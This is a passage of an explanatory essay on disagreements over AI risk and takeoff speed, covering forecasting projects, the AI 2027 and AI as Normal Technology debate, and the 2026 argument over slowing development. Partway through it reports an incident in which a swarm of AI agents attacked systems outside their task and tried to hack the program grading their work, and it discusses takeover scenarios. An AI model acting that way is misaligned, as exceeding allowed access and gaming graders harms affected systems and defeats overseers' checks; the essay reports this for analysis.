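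The groups' estimates were much closer when the questions covered a longer period and a wider set of harms: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population, and a fall in typical well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Median skeptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
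| At any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The rows are separate medians, so they do not add up exactly. They show that much of the disagreement is about *when* AI will do serious harm. One skeptic said their view of the risk would be "substantially different" if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

This is the best evidence in the project that assumptions about speed matter, but they do not explain the whole disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues also point to disagreement about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The strict definition of catastrophe explains only part of the gap. When they asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still 1% and 32%. They did not ask participants how dangerous AI would be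 if it took, say, one year to go from human-level ability to far beyond it, so we cannot calculate how much the gap would shrink if participants knew how long takeoff would last.

The project measured beliefs about risk, but not what people wanted done about it. People who disagreed widely about the risk might still have wanted similar responses. One skeptic thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die as to a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". Several others said they were worried about AI even though their estimates were low.

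### Searching for better questions

The participants may have missed better cruxes. The project also asked about events one at a time, so its results do not show what someone would believe if several surprising events happened together. The institute's *Conditional Trees* (2024) addressed both problems by interviewing AI experts about which events would change their minds and arranging those events in a tree, so that the probability of each depends on the ones before it. Superforecasters then judged the new questions for 2030 to be about nine times as informative, on average, as popular AI questions from forecasting sites. That is a big improvement on a low starting point, but a question can be very informative for one person without bringing two people's views closer together, as with the question about explosive growth.

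The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same experts repeatedly and so can record whether they change their minds as AI develops. One of its questions offers only three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, so respondents who think even the slow scenario is too fast have no option that matches their view. Because the scenarios stop in 2030, two people could also choose the same one and still disagree by four centuries about when AI will dominate the world.

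### Why so few people changed their minds

Adversarial collaborators in other fields don't often convert each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects, most of them in psychology and economics. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Nobody said the results had favored the other side more than their own, and five complained that their opponents had not changed their minds enough. All but two said they would do it again, and most thought the research was better than their usual work. These figures may make adversarial collaboration look more successful than it is, because everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project.

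Those scholars also had an advantage over the AI forecasters because they could design a study together and collect new data. Bowes and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, rigidity-of-extremes, or symmetry*, ran two studies with 6,181 participants in total to test competing theories about which political groups are slowest to change their beliefs in response to evidence. People who disagree about AI in 2100 can agree on what evidence to look for, but then they have to wait for it. During their eight weeks, the forecasters had to rely mostly on each other's arguments.

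The 2026 study of a Harvard audience involved a shorter encounter and is even harder to interpret. It compared people's views before and after a single public event, which can show whether opinions changed, but not whether finding a crux changed them. The audience also started out far more worried than the superforecasters.

In theory, hearing another person's forecast should be enough to change yours. According to Aumann's theorem, as stated in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, rational people who start with the same probabilities before seeing the evidence (their *priors*) must reach the same final probabilities if those final probabilities, and their rationality, are common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

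Suppose Ann and Ben both start at 50%. Ann sees evidence that favors a claim by 4 to 1 and moves to 80%. Ben sees separate evidence that counts against it by 2 to 1 and moves to 33%. When they tell each other their new probabilities, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was without hearing what it was. Both then combine the two pieces of evidence, which favor the claim by 2 to 1 overall, and arrive at 67%.

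One skeptic in the 2023 project reasoned a little like this, citing the "wisdom of the crowds" and doubling their forecast because most people's were higher. But most participants trusted only people who thought as they did. Apart from the question about growth by 2070, the most informative question for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their estimates of the risk had halved. The median concerned participant's forecast would fall to 6% if this happened and rise to 32% if it did not, while the median skeptic's would not change. This made it the most divergent question in the project. The skeptics were most interested in whether superforecasters would become more worried. Participants probably saw such changes of mind as signs that new evidence had appeared, and doubted that the other group would interpret it correctly.

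Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about whose judgment deserved more weight. One suggested that the concerned group relied on elaborate arguments because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why the future will differ from the past. Another thought this was probably right, but replied that a long, complicated argument is probably not a good one if it fails to persuade people with good forecasting records, especially since the superforecasters had little to lose by changing their minds.

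The theorem's assumption of identical priors is also doubtful here. Rosenberg and colleagues think the groups started with different priors and got little new evidence from talking. People with different priors can agree about every new piece of evidence and still end up with different probabilities. At the end of the project, the concerned group's median was 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the skeptics' was 0.12%, or odds of about 1 to 832. To bring the median skeptic up to 20%, new evidence would have to be 208 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. That is nearly eight bits of evidence, compared with the one bit at stake in Christiano's bet with Yudkowsky. The same evidence would raise the median concerned participant to 98% if they judged it equally strong.

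## The authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology compare their views

The forecasters in the 2023 project looked for future events that would bring their views closer. In November 2025, two teams with opposite expectations about AI published a joint essay listing eleven points on which they already agreed. Each team had published its own view that April, coincidentally two weeks apart. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, describes a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within three years. "AI as Normal Technology," by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and predicts that it will transform the economy over decades.

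### Two routes from research to the world

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that focuses on AI systems that can speed up AI research, so that each generation helps build the next. By the end of 2026, AI has made the company's software research 1.9 times as fast, and during 2027 its systems go from doing all the coding to superintelligence. In one ending, the United States and China each rely on AI for defense against the other, and the two systems make a deal between themselves. In the other, mediocre controls hold long enough for people to survive and muddle through. The team drafted the story one period at a time, then discarded it and started over. They meant it as a prediction rather than a recommendation. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, though their median dates were later.

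In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the development and adoption of a technology into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and eventually organizations, habits and laws adapt. The last stages make up economic diffusion, the spread of a technology into use across firms and institutions. Narayanan's slides of the same title use programming as an example. Large language models are the method, and an AI code editor is a product. Early adopters make simple apps for themselves, and much later people might expect software to fit each user.

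Narayanan and Kapoor expect delays at every stage. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until they redesigned their buildings and jobs around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Mistakes in the physical world also do more harm than mistakes in a game. AlphaZero became the world's best chess player within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars similarly learned from their own driving, but this took over two decades because each round of driving had to be safe.

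According to AI as Normal Technology, faster research would do little to speed up the transformation of an industry. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a new method needs two years of research, three of product development and twenty of reorganization. If AI did the research ten times as fast, the total would fall only from 25 years to 23.2.

AI 2027's argument depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, the government and the military, so it doesn't require most of the economy to adopt AI first. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own models, so an intelligence explosion could happen inside them while hospitals and factories changed little. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified systems and needs separate study. That is a large omission if governments' main reason for refusing to restrain AI companies is military,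 as the AI 2027 team expects.

### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable. They divide the path to disaster into two steps, in which capable systems first acquire power and people then lose control of them. They want to block the first step with ordinary engineering, such as audits, automatic shutoffs and rules that limit a system's access to what its task requires. The AI 2027 team doubts that people could keep power away from a superintelligence for long, so it puts more weight on alignment.

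The two accounts therefore support different policies. Narayanan and Kapoor favor *resilience*, or preparing society to withstand harm wherever it comes from. They oppose most *nonproliferation*, their term for limiting who can obtain powerful AI through measures such as licenses, export controls and bans on open weights. They argue that the knowledge is already widespread, that enforcement would get harsher as training got cheaper, and that one flaw could affect everyone if they all relied on a few models.

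In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups. They recommend the first three, which include early warning systems, research funding and protection for whistleblowers, however AI develops. The fourth group includes open models and more competition between developers. They acknowledge that these would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would cautiously go ahead with them and be ready to change course. That is reasonable if the danger develops slowly enough for governments to notice and respond, though changing course would not undo earlier open releases.

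### A dispute about the present

Scott Alexander and other members of the AI 2027 team replied in July 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They argued that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor had noted that institutions still use decades-old statistics to predict crime or medical risk. Alexander and his colleagues answered that individual professionals had bypassed their institutions. They cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

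Narayanan and Kapoor responded that September in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They distinguished deployment, which makes a tool available, from diffusion, which depends on how much people use it and for what. Nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. An American Medical Association survey had found that most doctors used AI, but that included having it transcribe their notes. Only about 12% said they had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

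Both sets of figures could be accurate, since a doctor who consults ChatGPT once a month counts as a user. Which figures matter depends on the danger. AI has to spread widely before it can replace most workers, but a few AI companies that use it intensively could start an intelligence explosion, and a criminal can misuse it even if institutions haven't changed how they work.

The two teams also disagreed about whether learning from the real world has to be slow. Alexander and his colleagues pointed out that some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so the twenty years that self-driving cars needed may reflect how inefficiently current AI learns. A reader who had taught people to ride motorcycles objected that beginners steer correctly without understanding how, possibly because they already have the right reflexes from walking and balancing, which an AI would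 have to acquire some other way.

Alexander's team saw the main disagreement as recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves AI. They expected it to begin within two to ten years and were surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discussed it. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that it wasn't a crux for them, because a better-designed AI would still face the same obstacles outside the laboratory. Evidence that AI can improve itself would confirm a central part of the Alexander team's argument, but Narayanan and Kapoor could accept it and still expect slow change, so the issue was not a double crux in CFAR's sense.

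### The eleven points

Asterisk's joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, began at a two-day workshop in July 2025, where Larsen, Kapoor and the researcher Nicholas Carlini looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then brought the two teams together and wrote the first draft. The essay defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply.

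| Both teams agree that | Type of agreement | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI is a normal technology until strong AGI | Near-term forecast | Whether it might stop being normal somewhat earlier |
| 2. Strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | Underlying model | Whether this could happen |
| 3. AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | Near-term forecast | How much the scores reveal about real work |
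| 4. Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029, and AI may still fail at simple tasks then | Near-term forecast | Whether fixing the failures takes five to ten years or much longer |
| 5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Long-term forecast | How much more it will matter |
| 6. Alignment is unsolved and needs research | Present fact and policy | Whether other controls can work on superhuman AI |
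| 7. Current AI should not control critical systems | Policy | Whether people might safely hand over control later |
| 8. AI companies need more transparency and independent audits | Policy | Nothing stated |
| 9. Governments need more expertise in AI | Policy | Nothing stated |
| 10. The spread of AI products is generally good | Policy | Nothing stated |
| 11. A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | Policy | Whether self-improvement would cause an explosion |

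Many of the shared forecasts are cautious. The third, for example, says only that it is *possible* that a single AI system will match or beat experts on all the leading benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and the teams could agree on that while giving it very different probabilities. Their agreement about the next few years also makes the larger dispute harder to settle, because if both teams expect a fairly ordinary world until strong AGI, an ordinary world in 2027 is little evidence for either view. The AI 2027 team expects the decisive evidence to arrive when there is little time left to act on it, which is much the same problem that Christiano and Yudkowsky had in finding a bet.

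The agreement on policy is more useful, because a government could require audits or protect whistleblowers without first deciding which team is right. Narayanan and Kapoor had already recommended many of these measures in April, though, and in July Alexander's team had described the pair as "75% allies and only 25% opponents". The joint essay collected existing agreement and left out the measures that would force a choice between the two accounts, such as limiting open weights or slowing down the leading companies.

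The teams agree much less about the underlying model than the second point suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework will have failed if strong AGI is developed and deployed within ten years. But they think that whether a system counts as strong AGI depends on its environment as well as its design. In their view, nobody can create strong AGI in a laboratory just by making language models larger, because it would have to learn through long contact with the world. The AI 2027 team thinks AI research can produce strong AGI first, with the effects on the world coming afterwards.

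### The same date for AGI, different decades for its effects

In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra calls the dispute over AI risk "secretly still mostly about timelines", because people who share a date for AGI can expect very different takeoffs. Suppose two people both think AI will be able to do all of scientists' thinking in 2028. One expects each later year to bring 100 years of technological progress at the old pace, and the other expects 1.5 years. The first person expects the technology that the old pace would have produced by 2128 to arrive in 2029, while the second expects it in about 2095.

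They would probably disagree about strategy as well. If a six-month lead in AI brings weapons that would otherwise have taken centuries to develop, the leading country may be able to dominate the rest, but if it brings nine months' worth of ordinary progress, other countries can catch up. Slowing down is also more useful if the first person is right, because a pause of a year or two could give people time to adjust to one century's technology before the next century's arrives.

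Cotra's explanation fits Narayanan and Kapoor if one accounts for their definition of AGI. Like Cotra's skeptics, they expect decades of product development, learning and reorganization. But because they think strong AGI requires contact with the world, they put much of that delay before AGI, whereas Cotra's skeptics put it after. The same forecast can therefore look like a distant date for AGI or a slow takeoff. Cotra also notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a milder version in mind. Their takeoff looks longer because they start measuring it earlier.

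Cotra's account leaves out the disagreement about control. Narayanan and Kapoor think companies and governments can control capable AI without solving alignment, and that this control doesn't look especially hard to achieve. Alexander and his colleagues compare ordinary cybersecurity to a defense that works against petty criminals but not against a determined spy agency. Someone could accept their comparison and still expect AI to take 50 years to become that dangerous.

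### Why the middle ground is hard to find

Many readers have looked for a position between the two works. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in their September reply that this is difficult because each is a worldview, with its own vocabulary, assumptions and standards of evidence. The AI 2027 team kept asking them what the world would look like in 2035 or 2045, and saw their lack of a scenario as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor thought such detailed forecasts made sense only within the AI 2027 worldview. They also said that if they were wrong, they would probably be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong.

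This is partly persuasive. Someone who thinks AI can redesign itself into a superintelligence in a year can't consistently believe that every improvement must wait for twenty years of experience in hospitals. But Narayanan and Kapoor say their economic and safety arguments overlap so little that a reader can accept one set and reject the other. The journalist Derek Thompson did so in 2026, agreeing with them that AI would change jobs slowly but not that ordinary policy could manage its dangers. Cotra's version of slow takeoff, which keeps the feedback loop but delays it until physical automation, is another coherent middle position.

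A policymaker who gives each account an even chance can look for policies that do well under both, without needing a middle forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this approach, which they call robustness. The choice is harder for open weights, because a policy that helps if one account is right may do harm if the other is.

### The forecasts in 2026

The AI 2027 team made many predictions that it could check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario's takeoff begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 65% of that pace, it would begin after 32 months and end after 51, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75%, at which the takeoff would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028.

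The predictions varied in accuracy. The AI Futures Project had expected a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best model got 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Weighting every prediction equally gives an overall score of 75%, but seven of the fifteen were about computing power, so the team averaged by category and reported the resulting lower figure. In an exchange published by Second Thoughts, one of the authors explained that the poor score for AI's effect on research speed came mostly from a lower estimate of the initial effect.

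The scenario also overstated centralization. In it, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind, but the team judged that the leading American companies were within two months of one another. This difference affects how many companies would have to agree to slow down, but a score for speed doesn't capture it.

Kokotajlo had made similar predictions in a 2021 essay about the years to 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the essay could pass for a slightly garbled history of what followed. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that it was remarkably accurate about the technology, but say it was mostly wrong about the effects on society, as Kokotajlo conceded to one of them. That supports their view that people can predict little about what AI will change from knowing what it can do.

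The economic evidence is less useful for deciding between the two views. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2026 that Thompson agreed with them about jobs because growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI. These trends are consistent with slow diffusion, but also with *AI 2027*, where most of the economy doesn't need to change before the intelligence explosion.

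### How far each team moved

The AI 2027 team changed its dates twice, first later and then earlier. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were both 2031. By the time of the joint essay, their medians were 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively. In December the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's earlier model had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. This brought the team a little closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that other bottlenecks limit what partial automation can do. But the team attributes its changes to events and better modeling, and does not say that Narayanan and Kapoor persuaded it.

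In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the project's forecasts earlier again, bringing the date for automated coding forward by more than a year. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved the forecasts earlier by a smaller amount after adding a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers.

The largest revision came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to outdo a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They were responding to METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. They calculated that this put AI's contribution to research speed five months ahead of the scenario, though in February they had graded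 reality as behind on the same measure.

Narayanan and Kapoor changed their views less. In their September 2025 reply, they admitted that they had been wrong to dismiss the feeling of very rapid adoption as a bias. New AI tools now reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them, even if they mostly decide not to. Narayanan and Kapoor did not change their view of how fast adoption actually is.

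They concede more in their response to Thompson, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. In 2025 they wrote that automated tools for finding software flaws tend to favor defenders. In 2026 they still thought defenders could adapt, but warned that AI might temporarily upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that schools, hospitals and power grids were at real risk. They also accepted that limiting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run. They were willing to consider voluntary testing before release, which could give defenders time to prepare, and called export controls on chips a modest intervention.

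They still preferred resilience. Open models were only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions could gain only months, which they wanted governments to spend protecting vulnerable systems. They also distinguished more clearly between AI's effect on jobs and its misuse, noting that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. Slow diffusion is therefore no longer a reason for calm about cyberattacks, and their case depends on how well defenders can prepare. Thompson's criticism prompted the essay, which also responded to new hacking abilities and the companies' efforts to help defenders.

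The evidence that changed the AI 2027 team's views in November was about AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor have said that a capabilities breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more skeptical of their views, with one exception. In a footnote to their September 2025 reply, they wrote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

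## The 2026 argument over slowing AI development

A year after Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that footnote, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an essay published on September 12, 2026, that recursive self-improvement had begun, and gave this as a reason to slow AI development. The dispute over SB 1047 had mostly been about when AI might become dangerous, with little said about how long a takeoff would last. In the autumn of 2026, people argued about takeoff speed directly, using forecasts, growth models and data from inside AI companies.

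### The call to pace the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were getting better at building their successors. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Someone who doubts that AI will soon improve itself rapidly could still share that fear, because badly controlled agents can do harm at any takeoff speed.

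His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limit the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, if they could find ways to verify compliance.

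Amodei did not want to stop training models. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks in any significant way. He compared studying those models to learn about such dangers to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. But he thought researchers could learn so much from current models that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

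OpenAI had already sounded cautious. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped for a slowdown. In September the company also announced in *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) that its agents could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but wrote that rapid self-improvement was not "necessarily an outcome we should pursue".

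According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both supported a slowdown, while President Trump refused to consider one because it would let China catch up. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump said. He was making an assumption about centralization, that whoever leads in AI can stay ahead. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would put the United States and the world in grave danger, and Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. Neither Trump's reply nor Guo's depended on how fast AI would improve itself.

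Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked why the AI industry should police itself. Anthropic was ahead in the race that Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. This objection would apply at any takeoff speed. Amodei (2026) partly answered it in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, slow the most advanced work and set speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

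### The scientists' warning

On September 28, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, published a paper on what would happen if AI took over AI research. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, notes that they wrote in a personal capacity. As GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarizes their argument, only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, but once AI can do their jobs, a company can copy it to add the equivalent of millions more. The copies can then build better systems that enlarge the workforce again, so years of progress might take months or less.

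The paper connects speed to centralization, as Bostrom did. During an intelligence explosion, a modest lead could become a decisive one, and even the prospect of such a lead could start an international conflict. Its recommendations therefore address both speed and centralization. Companies would report how much of their research AI does and how they spend their research money. Governments would prepare to shut down dangerous experiments, limit how fast capabilities grow, and make clear to other states how deterrence would work, so that nobody escalates by mistake.

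The paper says that an explosion could happen and calls the evidence preliminary. That is enough to justify the reporting requirements, which would impose little burden and would help governments find out whether an explosion had begun. It is a weaker basis for a speed limit, which would delay new medicines and other benefits. To decide whether a limit is worth the delay, a government needs some idea of how likely an explosion is.

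### How the feedback loop works

The loop could keep running without new chips. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or run them faster, and those researchers then improve the software again. Whether the process speeds up or fades depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

In a simple model, *A* is the quality of the software and *R* is all the research done so far:

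*A* = *R*^*r*

Research then proceeds at a speed proportional to *A*. The exponent *r* describes how much improvement research brings. To double *A*, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. But the researchers are now twice as fast, so the doubling takes

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long. If *r* is 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the last and takes 0.71 times as long. If *r* is 0.7, it needs 2.7 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long. Suppose the first doubling takes six months:

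| *r* | Second doubling | Time until software is 32 times as good | Time until it is about 1,000 times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 months | 17 months | 20 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 5 years | 27 years |

With *r* at 2, every later doubling in the model happens within about the first 20 months. That can't happen, because software can get only so much out of a chip, so the useful question is how many doublings come before the loop reaches such a limit. *r* may also fall as researchers use up the easier ideas.

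People who have studied the evidence disagree about whether *r* is above or below 1. Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors think the loop might overcome diminishing returns, which would mean *r* is above 1 for at least a while. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In the simple model, a loop sustains itself when *r* is 1, so this estimate would put *r* at 0.1 to 0.2, though Naam may measure strength differently. Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had sped up but that each unit of progress took more resources than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find.

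That finding makes an explosion less likely, but doesn't rule it out. Ideas also get harder to find in the first row of the table, where each doubling takes 41% more research than the one before, but the loop still runs away because the researchers' speed doubles each time. Garicano and Imas's conclusion counts against an explosion only to the extent that the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster than the researchers' speed.

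A more basic objection is that the model leaves out experiments. In the model, software twice as good makes research twice as fast, but researchers also need computing power to test their ideas by training AI models. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, six for thinking and programming and four for experiments on a fixed number of chips. An AI that thinks and programs 100 times as fast would finish in just over four weeks, only about 2.5 times as fast. The usual reply is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. If the AI could learn as much from half as many experiments, the project would take about two weeks, nearly five times as fast. The dispute over computing power is therefore partly about whether AI can learn to tell which experiments are worth running.

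### Measuring the acceleration

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to estimate how much AI was already speeding up the company's research. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of a standard index of AI capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

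The estimate depends a good deal on how METR analyzed the data. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure might arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work.

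METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If progress has doubled in speed, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. But this is an estimate of how much AI helps now, and is little evidence about *r*. A new tool can make research much faster once without making it keep accelerating. To show that the loop can sustain itself, researchers would need to see successive improvements arrive sooner and sooner on the same hardware, and Anthropic's hardware was still growing.

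METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that, by naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement was less than a year away, but acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear.

Outsiders can't check the most important evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found informative. The company said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, since the best evidence that AI research is speeding up may also help competitors speed up, but the redactions are a problem for anyone who wants the public to decide how fast AI should go. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's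 July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold, and a precaution tied to a threshold fails if the company can't tell when it has passed it.

OpenAI's figures show uneven progress. In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. If a research project needs both kinds of work, people still have to write much of that code, so the project's speed depends on them.

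METR's researchers have also struggled to find tests that are hard enough. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote that models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research requires, and that measuring those skills is becoming more difficult.

Anthropic reported that by August AI was doing 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Narayanan thought people had read too much into this. He argued that a company can delegate tasks without automating the whole process, and can automate the process without making faster progress. He cited software engineering as a precedent, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. These teams ship products moderately faster and still need engineers, and it is not clear that users have better software. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard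 to specify but essential.

Narayanan nevertheless considers fully autonomous self-improvement a better target for regulation than superintelligence, or than thresholds based on computing power or harm. He thinks human bottlenecks help keep people in control, and fully autonomous self-improvement would remove those bottlenecks. Amodei wants speed limits because he believes the self-improvement loop has started. Narayanan thinks the evidence does not show this, but he can agree to regulate the loop because his reason depends on what would happen if people left it, not on how soon they will.

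### A skeptic and a convert

Naam, a futurist and novelist who predicted the boom in solar power and batteries, is usually optimistic about technology. Naam expected AI to improve very quickly compared with almost any other technology, but not explosively. According to Smith's summary, Naam argued that AI could automate only short stretches of research, that each gain in ability would bring a smaller gain in speed, and that faster progress would take exponentially more money and computing power. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

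Later evidence has undercut that last argument. Naam made it on September 27, about five weeks before METR published its estimate, and Garicano and Imas, who also doubt that an explosion is coming, accept that progress has sped up. The other arguments don't depend on it. Naam also acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he "could well be next".

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even a couple of months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He said he had spent three months debating the question and watching AI advance in fields where answers are easy to check.

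Progress in mathematics influenced Patel most. In 2024 models could barely solve high school competition problems, and two years later they solved a Millennium Prize problem. The philosopher Toby Ord had pointed out that AI was automating proofs but showed little sign of asking powerful questions or discovering new fields. Patel replied that AI had solved the Millennium problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them even less. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a good new concept is worth more to them than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies mostly want whatever makes their models better, even if nobody can explain why it works. Patel gave the example of the transformer, which he thinks someone could have invented two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

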